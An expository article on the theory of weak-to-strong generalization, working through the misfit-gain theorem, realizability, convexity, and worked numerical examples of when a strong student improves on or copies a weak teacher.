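# Weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model can represent the target task

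## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and what does it mean for a task to be realizable?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, fine-tuned on the answers of a less capable one, ends up better at the task than the model that supplied the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, while studying how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers steer language models with human ratings and demonstrations, which works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. They may no longer be able to if a model writes a million lines of intricate code. The group used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a larger one to stand in for the superhuman system.

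In essay scoring, for example, the task is to give each essay a number from 1 to 5, and the true score is the average that a large panel of expert readers would give. A researcher fine-tunes a small pretrained model, called the weak model or teacher, on essays with their true scores. The weak model then scores a new batch of essays, often wrongly. The researcher fine-tunes a larger pretrained model, called the strong model or student, on the weak model's scores for that batch, without using the experts' scores. The researcher then compares both models' scores with the experts' on further essays.

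In the 2023 experiments, the teacher was a model of roughly GPT-2's ability and the student was GPT-4. Across 22 language classification tasks, the student typically closed about half of the performance gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 fine-tuned on true labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

Researchers have since gone well past those figures by filtering, reweighting or correcting the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts which weak labels are correct, and reports results close to those of training on true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand and closed 23 percent of the gap, while agents built on Claude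 Opus 4.6 found a method that closed 97 percent. When another of the agents' methods was applied to Anthropic's production training, the improvement was within the noise.

It is not obvious why the plain method, in which the student simply fits the teacher's labels, works at all, since training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, the student should end up imitating the teacher perfectly and not improving on it. They saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose early in training, then fell before it had gone through the data once. But they also found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though a larger model should be better at copying.

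So something limits how closely the student imitates the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups recent theories by the limit they propose: the student has greater capacity than the teacher, it has heavier or different regularization (penalties that favour simple functions), or its training stops early. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point to the set of functions that fine-tuning can reach. If no function in that set reproduces some of the teacher's mistakes, the student cannot copy them, however long it trains.

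### Representations, heads and the strong class

A pretrained model turns an input x into a vector of numbers, its representation h(x). In the simplest kind of fine-tuning the representation stays fixed and training fits only a small function on top of it, the head. The head is usually linear, that is, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With head f, the student's score for an essay is f(h(x)). The strong class V collects everything that can come out of this:

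V = { f(h(·)) : f is an allowed head }

The teacher has its own representation and head, but the theory uses only the resulting function w. The same is true of the target t, the function that gives each essay its true score. "Strong" refers to the quality of a model's representation, not its size. Charikar and colleagues found that when pretraining data were scarce, a less expressive model could have the better representation and therefore count as the strong model.

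To compare two scorers f and g, take the average squared difference of their scores over the distribution P from which the essays come:

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²], with x drawn from P

Two scorers are at distance 0.25 if they differ by half a point on every essay, or if they agree on three quarters of the essays and differ by a full point on the rest. The distance d is measured in squared points, and its square root behaves like ordinary length.

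A toy version of the essay task shows the quantities that matter. Suppose the strong representation has just two features, a for the quality of the argument and b for the quality of the language. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The experts' scores follow

t = 3 + a + ½b

The teacher also responds to length, a third feature l of the same kind, which the strong representation lacks. It gives the argument half the weight it deserves:

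w = 3 + ½a + ½b + ½l

The student fits a linear head to the teacher's scores. Since a and b carry no information about length, the best fit is s = 3 + ½a + ½b.

| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Weak error | d(w, t) | 0.50 |
| Student error | d(s, t) | 0.25 |
| Misfit | d(s, w) | 0.25 |
| Gain | d(w, t) − d(s, t) | 0.25 |

The student no longer has the teacher's bias towards long essays, but it still doesn't take argument into account. Misfit is the loss that remains on the weak labels after training, so a researcher can measure it without true scores. The researcher wants to know the gain, but measuring that directly requires true scores. Charikar and colleagues show that for realizable tasks the gain is at least as large as the misfit, provided that V contains every weighted average of its members.

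### Realizable tasks and approximation error

A task is realizable for the strong class V if t belongs to V: some allowed head f satisfies f(h(x)) = t(x). In the toy task it does, with weights 1 and ½ and constant 3. Where no head matches the target, the approximation error gives the size of the failure:

ε = inf d(v, t), over all v in V

The infimum is the largest number that none of these distances falls below. Here ε is a property of the class, fixed before any learning, though textbooks often use ε for the error that a learner may make. Suppose the experts give extra credit when argument and language match, so that t = 3 + a + ½b + 0.3ab. A linear head cannot multiply features, and the product ab is uncorrelated with a and with b, so the nearest member of V is still 3 + a + ½b. That leaves ε = 0.3² = 0.09, which means this head's scores are typically off by 0.3 points. If heads can also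 multiply two features, ε drops to zero with the representation unchanged.

All of this is relative to the distribution P. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) notes that a function with zero error may still differ from the target on inputs that the distribution never produces. If P contains only school essays, a head may match the experts on all of them and still be badly wrong on legal briefs. Diochnos adopts a stricter convention, under which the class must contain every possible target. He shows that this is equivalent to requiring zero error under every distribution, since a distribution may put all its weight on one input. The weak-to-strong theorem requires realizability only under P, and its guarantee applies only under P.

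V can come arbitrarily close to the target t without containing it. Suppose the experts give 2 to every essay below a certain standard of language and 4 to every essay above it, while language quality varies continuously. The allowed heads are smooth S-shaped curves from 2 to 4, of any steepness. Making the curve steeper brings the error as close to zero as one likes, but no smooth curve has the jump itself, so ε = 0 even though t lies outside V.

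Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses*, call the two conditions strict and non-strict realizability. In their example, the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the class consists of all functions that are nonzero at only finitely many inputs. The target gives each number k the label k, so it is not in the class. Replacing its values with zero after the first N inputs gives a function that is in the class. If the probability of k falls off like 1/k³, this function's average absolute error goes to zero as N grows.

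They show that the two conditions coincide when the parameters range over a compact set (for finitely many weights, a closed and bounded one) and the outputs depend continuously on them. Capping the steepness of the S-shaped curves would meet these requirements, and a best curve would then exist, at a positive distance from the target. Linear heads on finitely many features need no cap, because the functions they can represent form a finite-dimensional space, which contains its own limits. The distinction can therefore matter only for richer kinds of fine-tuning. Even there it does little to weaken the bound on the gain, because an inequality that holds for members of V arbitrarily close to the target also holds for the target, as long as the student's best fit to the teacher exists.

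Learning theory distinguishes the realizable setting from the agnostic one. In the realizable setting, some function in the learner's class has zero error, so the learner succeeds if its own error is near zero. The agnostic setting, as Diochnos describes it, makes no assumption about where the labels come from, and they may even be partly random. The learner then succeeds if its error is not much above that of the best function in its class.

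Weak-to-strong training doesn't fit neatly into either the realizable or the agnostic setting. The student's labels come from w, and we assume nothing about w, so the problem is agnostic with respect to the training data. The realizability assumption applies to t, which is not used in training. Textbook results for the realizable case, where enough data drive the error towards zero, therefore do not apply. In the toy task, the student's error would stay at 0.25 even with unlimited essays and a flawless optimizer.

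### Reachable functions, knowledge and training

Realizability is an assumption about which functions the strong model can reach through one particular kind of fine-tuning. This is narrower than the claim that the model already "knows" the task, although Burns and colleagues encourage something like that reading when they describe the performance of a strong model trained on true labels as "everything the strong model knows". On a subset of their language tasks, linear heads trained on true labels over the frozen model averaged 72 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels averaged 82 percent, with the same pretraining in both cases. Accuracies from finite data do not measure ε, but a ten-point difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed stock of knowledge determines what the model can reach.

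They also fine-tuned the model on weak labels first and then trained a linear head on true labels, which reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had changed the representation, and so had changed the class of functions that a linear head can represent. A theory that assumes a fixed h is therefore exact for training a head but only an idealization of full fine-tuning.

Training may also fail to find a perfect head even when one exists. Tsir Cohen and colleagues give an extreme case in which even true labels are not enough. They split the inputs between 0 and 1 into infinitely many shrinking intervals. On each interval, the label is either 0 or a large number, and the large numbers grow faster than the intervals shrink. The class contains every combination of choices, so the task is realizable. But any finite sample misses infinitely many intervals, and for every learning procedure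 there is a target on which its expected error is infinite. Scores between 1 and 5 rule out infinite error. The more ordinary problem with weak labels is that they point to the wrong member of V.

The teacher's function w need not lie in V, and the student is better off if it does not. If we add length to the strong representation in the toy task, the target is still in V, so the task is still realizable, but w is now in V as well. The best fit to the teacher is then the teacher itself, and misfit and gain are both zero. The remark about perfect imitation under unlimited data describes this case, and it holds only if the student can express everything its teacher does. Burns and colleagues suspect that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would put a human supervisor's judgements, including the errors, in V or close to it. Enlarging the strong class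 can therefore make the task realizable but also remove the student's advantage over its teacher.

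## What does the theorem guarantee, and how is it proved?

How much the student gains over its teacher depends on where the strong class V lies relative to the teacher w and the target t. Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues makes this precise. If V is convex, t belongs to V, and s is the member of V nearest to w, then

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

In other words, the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

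### The hypotheses

The theorem has four conditions:

1. Outputs are real numbers, and the average squared difference over one distribution P serves both as the training loss and as the measure of error.
2. The representation stays fixed, and the allowed heads form a convex set. For any two allowed heads f and g and any λ between 0 and 1, the head λf + (1 − λ)g is also allowed.
3. The student is the exact projection of w onto V, so no other member of V has a smaller loss on the weak labels.
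4. The task is realizable, so t belongs to V.

Convexity is a property of the set of heads, so a single head may have a graph of any shape. The linear heads form a convex set because a weighted average of linear functions is linear. The linear heads whose weights stay between fixed limits also form a convex set. If every linear score is passed through an S-shaped curve, the resulting set is no longer convex. Averaging two curves that rise steeply at different points gives a curve with two steps, and no head in the set has that shape.

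Condition 3 describes a student with unlimited weakly labelled data and a perfect optimizer. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) note that exactly one best fit exists if V is convex and closed, as it is for unrestricted linear heads on finitely many features.

The theorem places no conditions on the teacher. The teacher may have learned from very little data, and its errors may be systematic, so they need not average to zero or be independent of the input. The strong model's representation doesn't have to be better than the teacher's, except that t must be reachable from it. This generality is unusual, because an argument that the student averages out the teacher's errors would need those errors to behave like noise.

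### The proof

If a small step from the student towards the target reduced the distance to the teacher, the student would not be the best fit to the weak labels. The teacher therefore cannot lie in the same general direction from the student as the target does, which limits how close the teacher can be to the target.

V is convex because the set of heads is convex. For any two allowed heads f and g, condition 2 also allows the head λf + (1 − λ)g, whose score on x is the average λf(h(x)) + (1 − λ)g(h(x)).

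Now take any v in V. Writing v − w as (v − s) + (s − w) and expanding the square gives

(1)  d(v, w) = d(v, s) + d(s, w) + 2E[(v − s)(s − w)]

The expectation at the end is the cross term. Since s is the projection of w, d(v, w) is at least d(s, w). Subtracting d(s, w) from both sides of (1) therefore leaves

(2)  d(v, s) + 2E[(v − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0

This does not yet settle the sign of the cross term, because a large d(v, s) could make up for a negative one. The remedy is to choose v very close to s, on the line segment from s to t. For λ between 0 and 1, let

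v_λ = s + λ(t − s) = (1 − λ)s + λt

Inequality (2) holds only for members of V, so v_λ has to be one:

- t is in V, by realizability.
- (1 − λ)s + λt is therefore in V as well, by convexity.

The rest of the argument uses neither assumption. Because v_λ − s equals λ(t − s), the distance d(v_λ, s) is λ² d(s, t), while the cross term shrinks only in proportion to λ. Inequality (2) becomes

λ² d(s, t) + 2λE[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0

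Dividing by λ and letting λ go to zero removes the first term:

(3)  E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0

Finally, set v = t in equation (1):

d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]

By (3), the last term is not negative, and dropping it gives the theorem. Keeping it gives an exact account of the gain. With C for the cross term E[(t − s)(s − w)],

gain = misfit + 2C

In geometric terms, w, s and t are the corners of a triangle whose side lengths are the square roots of the distances d. Inequality (3) means that the angle at s is at least a right angle, so the squared length of the side from w to t is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides.

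Charikar and colleagues call this the Pythagorean theorem for projections and cite Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019). Under the textbook's theorem of that name, projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any member of the set. This is weaker than what they prove, because it would show that the student is no worse than its teacher but would not give the misfit term. Inequality (3) corresponds instead to the condition for a minimum over a convex set, which is in the same chapter. At the minimum, the slope towards any other member of the set is never negative. Here the quantity to minimize is d(v, w), and its slope from s towards t is 2C.

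The textbook version covers finitely many dimensions, but a class of functions may need infinitely many. *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (2026) contains the general version for Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles even in infinitely many dimensions. It also contains the converse, that if a member of V satisfies the inequality against every other member, it must be the projection.

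The same argument covers a student that has not quite reached the best fit. Suppose the trained function ŝ has a loss on the weak labels that exceeds the minimum by δ. Since ŝ is also in V, the theorem applies with ŝ in place of t and gives d(ŝ, w) ≥ d(ŝ, s) + d(s, w). So d(ŝ, s) ≤ δ, and the square root of ŝ's error is at most √δ larger than that of the exact projection s. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove a similar guarantee for near-minimizers under a broader family of losses.

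### A worked example

Let each input be a pair of signs (x1, x2), with all four pairs equally likely. The target and the teacher are

t = 2x1 + x2

w = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + x1x2

The teacher gives both signs, x1 and x2, too little weight and adds a product, x1x2, that the target does not contain. The student fits a linear head on x1 and x2. Because x1x2 is uncorrelated with both signs, the best fit leaves it out, giving s = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2.

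| x1 | x2 | Target t | Teacher w | Student s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The teacher's squared errors are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the weak error is 1.5. The student's are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the student error is 0.5. Student and teacher differ by one point on every input, so the misfit is 1. The gain, 1.5 − 0.5, is also 1, so the theorem's bound holds with equality.

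The teacher is exactly right on the first input, and the student is off by one point. The theorem bounds an average over P, so the student can still do worse than the teacher on particular inputs or groups of inputs. If the first row stood for an important kind of case, replacing the teacher with the student would make the scores for those cases worse.

### When the gain equals the misfit

For an unrestricted linear head and a realizable target, the gain equals the misfit. The proof took a step from s towards t. If V contains all linear functions of the features, it also contains the points reached by stepping from s directly away from t. The same reasoning applied to those points shows that the cross term cannot be positive either, so C = 0.

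*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), which applies the same geometry to self-improving models, notes this equality for projections onto affine sets, which contain the whole line through any two of their members. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, express it in terms of the teacher's error, w − t. A linear student keeps the part of that error that its features can express and removes the rest, which is the misfit. In the worked example, the teacher's error is −0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + x1x2, and the student keeps the first two terms and removes the third.

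Charikar and colleagues tested the realizable case on synthetic data. They generated targets by putting random linear heads on a randomly initialized five-layer network and gave the strong model that same network as its representation, so every target was in V. The teacher's representation came from a two-layer network trained on ten other tasks. On 100 new tasks, with 2,000 examples at each stage, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. Because the heads were linear, the algebra implies equality except for errors from finite samples and imperfect optimization. The close match confirms that these errors were small in this set-up, but it is not independent evidence that the assumptions hold for real models.

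If V has a boundary, the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the only allowed heads are a·x1 with a between 0 and 1, and let t = 0.5x1 and w = 2x1. Matching the teacher would require a = 2, but the closest allowed value is a = 1, so s = x1. The weak error is 1.5² = 2.25, the student error is 0.5² = 0.25 and the misfit is 1. The gain is 2, twice the misfit. The cross term is 0.5, and it is positive because the limit on a keeps the student from moving closer to the teacher, which in this example would also take it further from the target.

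Limits on the weights are harmless only if the target also satisfies them. Ridge regression, a common way to train linear heads, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the teacher is perfect, with w = t = x1, and the penalty is strong enough to halve the weight, so that s = 0.5x1. The weak error is zero and the student error is 0.25, so the student is worse than its teacher even though the target is linear in the student's features.

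This does not contradict the theorem, because s is the projection of w onto only those linear heads whose weight is at most 0.5 in size, and t is not one of them. For the theorem to apply to a regularized student, the target must be in the class of functions that the student can reach under the penalty. Li and Cai analyse ridge students and other learners whose output depends linearly on the labels. They show that the learner must be an orthogonal projection, which ridge regression is not, for the student's error to equal, for every target and every teacher, the sum of the student's error when trained on true labels and the teacher's error as training transmits it.

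### Why convexity is needed

Suppose a student must give every input the same score, either 0 or 3. The target is 0 everywhere, so the task is realizable. The teacher gives 1.6 everywhere. The squared distance from the teacher's score is 1.6² = 2.56 for 0 and 1.4² = 1.96 for 3, so the student chooses 3. The student error is then 3² = 9, while the weak error is 2.56.

The proof fails at the line marked for convexity. A small step from 3 towards the target would give a score such as 2.9, which is closer to the teacher's 1.6, but the class contains no such score. The cross term is (0 − 3)(3 − 1.6) = −4.2. If the student could use every score between 0 and 3, it would copy the teacher's 1.6 and do equally well.

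Realizability still limits the damage when the class is not convex. The target is in V and the student is the best fit, so the student is at least as close to the teacher as the target is. In terms of ordinary length,

√d(s, t) ≤ √d(s, w) + √d(w, t) ≤ 2√d(w, t)

Squaring shows that the student's error is at most four times the weak teacher's error. The factor in the example is about 3.5, and it approaches 4 as the teacher's score falls towards 1.5, the midpoint between the two available scores. So the improvement over the teacher depends on both assumptions, while realizability alone only limits how much worse than the teacher the student can be.

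A fine-tuned network's reachable functions generally do not form a convex set, and Charikar and colleagues say plainly that their theorems do not apply then, although the gain also tracked the misfit in their tests with some non-convex heads. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid projection onto a convex set altogether. Instead of proving that the cross term is non-negative, they bound its size. They treat the teacher as random, for instance because its training data are random, and take averages over teachers and students as well as inputs. Let m be the average of the teachers that could have led to a given student. For squared loss, their result is

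student error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2√(student error × E[(s − m)²])

where every term is now an average of this wider kind. The inequality requires neither convexity nor realizability, but it guarantees an improvement only if the last term is smaller than the misfit. In the example with the scores 0 and 3, there is only one teacher, so m = 1.6 and the last term is 2 × 3 × 1.4 = 8.4. The right-hand side is 2.56 − 1.96 + 8.4 = 9, which is exactly the student's error. The bound is correct there, but it gives no reason to train the student. A student close to the average of many possible teachers would make the last term small, and the bound would then be useful.

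### What follows for student and teacher

Under the theorem's conditions, the student is never worse than its teacher on average. Misfit cannot be negative, so the gain cannot be either, and any disagreement that remains after training means the student is strictly better. This holds whether the disagreement comes from scattered mistakes or a consistent bias. Charikar and colleagues observe that misfit in this setting is always in the right direction, and contrast this with classification, where the kind of disagreement may matter.

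Misfit is also a lower bound on the weak error. It is the distance from the teacher to the nearest member of V, and the target is in V, so the target cannot be closer. In the worked example, a researcher who sees a misfit of 1 and trusts realizability can conclude, without any true scores, that the teacher's root-mean-square error is at least one point. The actual error is about 1.22. The bound does not depend on convexity, so it also holds in the example with the scores 0 and 3, where the misfit is 1.96 and the weak error is 2.56.

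Researchers who have a few true scores can use the bound to partly test the assumptions. If they find that the weak error is clearly smaller than the misfit, then either the target is not in V or training stopped well short of the best fit. A weak error larger than the misfit is consistent with realizability but does not prove it.

Misfit is a poor guide for choosing a teacher, however. Suppose a second teacher in the worked example gives the scores 2x1x2, which are unrelated to the target. The best linear fit is zero everywhere, so the misfit and the gain are both 4, four times as large as with the first teacher. But the weak error is 9, so the student's error is 5 instead of 0.5. The student gains more only because this teacher had more error to remove. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for weak models with large misfits, but this example shows that misfit can't be the only criterion.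 Li and Cai prove that, with several teachers, choosing the mixture with the largest gain can leave a student arbitrarily worse than the best mixture would.

Charikar and colleagues propose choosing the teacher with the smallest weak error minus misfit. For a realizable task and an unrestricted linear head, that difference equals the student's error, which is 0.5 for the first teacher and 5 for the second. But estimating the weak error requires true labels, which could be used to measure each student's error directly. Unlabelled data cannot replace these labels. Li and Cai show that even when the target is known to be in the linear class, unlabelled data determine every teacher's gain but may not determine which teacher, or which mixture of teachers, produces the best student.

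## When does the student learn the target exactly, and when does it copy the teacher?

Theorem 1 guarantees that the student improves on the teacher, but not that it matches the target. In the worked example with two signs, the student removed only two thirds of the weak error.

The student matches the target if and only if misfit equals weak error. If s equals t, the student is as far from the teacher as the target is, so the two quantities are equal. Conversely, if they are equal, the theorem implies that the student error is zero. A researcher with some true labels can check whether the equality holds, but the equality doesn't explain which teachers satisfy it.

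### The condition for an exact match

As the previous section noted, a member s of a convex class V is the projection of the teacher exactly when E[(v − s)(s − w)] is at least zero for every v in V. The student therefore matches the target exactly when the target itself meets this condition. Putting t in place of s and reversing the sign gives, for a realizable task and a convex class,

s = t if and only if E[(w − t)(v − t)] ≤ 0 for every v in V

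The teacher's error, in other words, must have no component along any direction in which the student can leave the target.

With an unrestricted linear head, a student that can move away from t in one direction can also move in the opposite direction, so the expectation must be zero for both. The student therefore learns t exactly only if the teacher's error averages zero and is uncorrelated with every strong feature. The average must be zero because the head includes a constant, so if the teacher marks every essay half a point too high, the student will too.

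Take the target t = 2x1 + x2 from the worked example, with a new teacher

w = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2

This teacher is off by one point on every input. But the product x1x2 averages zero and is uncorrelated with x1 and with x2, so the best linear fit is 2x1 + x2 and the student's error is zero. The teacher 2.5x1 + x2 is more accurate, off by only half a point on every input, but it produces a worse student. Its error is a multiple of x1, so the student copies all of it and has a mean squared error of 0.25.

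When the target lies on the boundary of the class, the student may learn it exactly even though its features can express the teacher's error. For example, suppose the allowed heads are a·x1 with a between 0 and 1, and the target is t = x1. The teacher w = 2x1 has the error x1, which is perfectly correlated with the only feature. But the student can move away from t only by reducing a, and the expected product of that change, (a − 1)x1, and the teacher's error is a − 1, which is never positive. The student therefore learns s = t. If the teacher's error instead points into the class, as with w = 0.5x1, the student copies the teacher.

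A researcher who knows the direction of a teacher's bias can constrain the student so that it doesn't copy the bias. In the essay task, suppose the strong representation includes length and the researcher forbids the student from giving it positive weight. The target gives length zero weight, which is on the boundary of what the constraint allows, so the student drops the teacher's bonus for long essays. The same constraint would not stop the student from copying a penalty for long essays.

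For linear heads, an exact match is harder to get than these examples suggest. Suppose the teacher is itself the exact least-squares fit to the true scores on its own features. Its error is then uncorrelated with those features, and so E[w(w − t)] = 0. Subtracting E[(w − t)²] from both sides gives

E[t(w − t)] = −d(w, t)

Since t belongs to V, an exact match requires the left-hand side to be zero, which makes the weak error zero. A student of a perfectly trained linear teacher therefore learns the target exactly only if the teacher already has. A least-squares fit that lacks some of the relevant features understates the target, and a student that can represent the target can also represent at least part of this shortfall. For example, suppose the teacher's only feature is x1 + x1x2. Its best fit to 2x1 + x2 is w = x1 + x1x2, with a weak error of 3. The student learns s = x1, with an error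 of 2.

Real teachers learn from limited data, so their errors also include chance patterns from their training samples, which a student may be able to discard completely. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in high-dimensional linear regression, the student suppresses the teacher's random variation in directions where the student's features vary little, but the student's performance is limited by the part of the target that the teacher's features cannot express.

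### Choosing teachers by the error that the student keeps

A linear student's error is the part of the teacher's error that the strong features can express, and Li and Cai use this fact to build a theory of how to choose supervisors. They prove that, for a realizable task, the student's error cannot exceed the teacher's. If there are enough dimensions inside and outside the strong class, teachers with the same error can produce students with any error from zero up to that value. Knowing how strongly several teachers' errors correlate doesn't narrow this range.

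In Li and Cai's illustration, the teachers' errors have average squared sizes of 4 and 1 in two perpendicular directions, and the student can represent only one of them. The weak error is 5 in either case. The student inherits only the error in the direction it can represent, which is 4 if that direction has the larger error and 1 if it has the smaller. Adding an approximation error of 2 gives total student errors of 6 and 3.

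Mixing teachers can also cancel inherited errors, because a linear student trained on the average of several teachers' labels is the average of the students that each teacher would have produced alone. Suppose the target is 2x1 + x2 and the teachers are 3x1 + x2 + 2x1x2 and x1 + x2 + 2x1x2. Each teacher has a weak error of 5 and would produce a student with an error of 1. Averaging their labels gives a weak error of 4 but a student error of zero. A researcher who chose by teacher accuracy would prefer a third teacher, 2.5x1 + x2, whose weak error is only 0.25, and would get a worse student. Li and Cai prove that the mixture with the smallest weak error can produce a student whose excess error is arbitrarily many times larger than that of the student from the best mixture.

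Unlabelled data may fail to identify the best mixture (see the previous section), so the researcher needs some true labels. The number required depends on the number of teachers rather than on the size of the strong representation. With n true labels, Li and Cai bound the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights by a constant times k/n, where k is at most the number of teachers minus one and the constant depends on the size and noise of the labels. With five teachers, for example, k is at most 4 regardless of how many features the strong model has.

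These results hold for squared loss and for a learner whose output depends linearly on the labels, with the same settings for every teacher. All the experiments are synthetic. In one collection of teachers with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. We can't infer from this how far accuracy and value diverge among real language models, and Li and Cai leave that question open.

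### Why random label noise is easier

If labels are wrong at random, a learner can recover the target without any of these conditions. Suppose each label is y = t(x) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero at every input. The average loss of any function v is then

E[(v − y)²] = d(v, t) + E[ξ²]

The cross term is zero because the noise ξ averages to zero wherever a candidate function v differs from the target t. The noise therefore adds the same amount to every function's loss, so t remains the best fit in any class that contains it. The class can be arbitrarily rich and need not be convex, although a richer class generally requires more data.

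The argument for yes-or-no labels is similar. Suppose each label is flipped with probability η, independently of everything else, and let R be the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label if it is right and the label was flipped, or if it is wrong and the label was not. Its rate of disagreement is

η(1 − R) + (1 − η)R = η + (1 − 2η)R

When labels are flipped at random with probability η below one half, a classifier's expected rate of disagreement with them rises with its true error R. Random flips therefore preserve the order of the classifiers. Diochnos gives this as the reason that choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements still works. At η = 0.3, classifiers with true errors of 10 and 20 percent disagree with 34 and 38 percent of the labels. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so the learner needs more examples to detect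 it. The flip rate may vary between inputs, as long as it stays below one half for each one.

A weak model's labels violate this last requirement. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a fixed teacher is a deterministic function, so its flip rate at each input is either 0 or 1. Where the rate is 1, collecting more labels only repeats the mistake. Random noise satisfies the condition for an exact match in every class that contains the target, whereas a teacher's error may satisfy it in one class and violate it in a slightly larger one.

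Pooling labels from many supervisors helps only with errors they do not share. If a panel of raters disagrees about individual essays but every rater prefers long ones, averaging removes the disagreement but keeps the preference for length. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses an extreme case where the teacher's function class lacks a factor that matters for the task. The factor never enters the training signal, so neither averaging nor further imitation can recover it.

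### What a richer class costs

In the essay task, adding length to the strong features removed the gain. In general, a richer class is more likely to contain the target, but it also gives the student more candidates from which to choose its best fit to the teacher. This can lower the misfit but never raise it, and the guaranteed gain falls with the misfit. The example with the teacher w = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2, whose weak error is 1, shows the effect of adding features to the linear head.

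| Features in the head | Approximation error | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x1x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The student cannot express the target with x1 alone, and it copies the teacher when it has all three features. It improves on the teacher only with the class between these two.

This pattern holds for any unrestricted linear head. Once the class contains the target, the student error equals the weak error minus the misfit. Extra features cannot increase the misfit, so they can never reduce the student error. A feature raises the student error only if it helps to express the teacher's error. For example, a third sign x3 that neither the target nor the teacher uses would receive no weight and do no harm. A large gain therefore requires a class that contains the target and excludes most of what the teacher gets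 wrong.

In a Bayesian version of the objection, the student ends up copying the teacher given enough labels. Each function in the strong class is a hypothesis about where the labels come from, and pretraining sets the prior odds. Suppose the hypotheses allow for label noise with variance 1, and the prior odds are a million to one for t over w. Every label from w shifts the log odds towards w, on average by half the weak error. In the example that is 0.5 per label, so 28 labels cancel the million-to-one advantage. Good pretraining therefore delays imitation but cannot prevent it if w has any prior probability.

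If V does not contain w, the same Bayesian learner usually settles on the member of V nearest to w, which is the student s of Theorem 1. The Bayesian argument does not contradict the theorem, because the two describe the same learner under different assumptions about whether V contains w.

A student could represent every rule a teacher uses and still be unable to imitate the teacher. For example, if the teacher reports the average of two scoring rules' scores, a student that can apply either rule but cannot average them cannot reproduce those labels. A convex class that contains both rules also contains their average, so the convexity assumption that the proof needs also makes some teachers easier to copy.

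In the Bayesian picture, limiting the teacher's total influence can keep the student from copying its errors. If each new label counts for less than the one before, and the weights add up to a finite total, the evidence for w stays bounded and a strong enough prior for t can outweigh it. Giving every label a tenth of its weight would only delay the point at which the odds favor w, from 28 labels to 277. Limiting the teacher's influence also restricts how much the student can learn from the teacher's correct answers.

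### Students that do not reach the best fit

Early stopping, regularization and an added loss term keep the student from reaching its best fit to the teacher. They can therefore produce a gain even if V contains w, though Theorem 1 no longer guarantees one.

Early stopping works if training picks up the target sooner than the teacher's mistakes. Give the head all three features from the table, but shrink the third to a tenth of its size, so that the representation supplies x1, x2 and 0.1x1x2. The class is unchanged, since a weight ten times as large makes up for the shrinkage. What changes is the speed of learning. Suppose the weights start at zero and follow gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared loss. After training time T, each feature's contribution has reached the fraction

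1 − exp(−σ²T)

of its final value, where σ² is the average square of the feature. That average is 1 for x1 and x2 but only 0.01 for the third feature. At T = 5 the student has learned over 99 percent of the target and about 5 percent of the teacher's mistake, and its error is 0.003. By T = 100 the error has climbed to 0.40, and it approaches 1, the weak error, as training continues. The rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed follows a similar course.

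The outcome depends on the scale of the features. If x1 and x2 were the small features and x1x2 the large one, a student stopped at T = 5 would have learned nearly all of the teacher's mistake and very little of the target. Early stopping thus replaces the assumption that V excludes the teacher's errors with the assumption that the student learns the target before those errors. The researcher also has to choose when to stop. Held-out weak labels don't help, because they contain the same mistakes, so the average loss on them keeps falling as the student moves towards the teacher.

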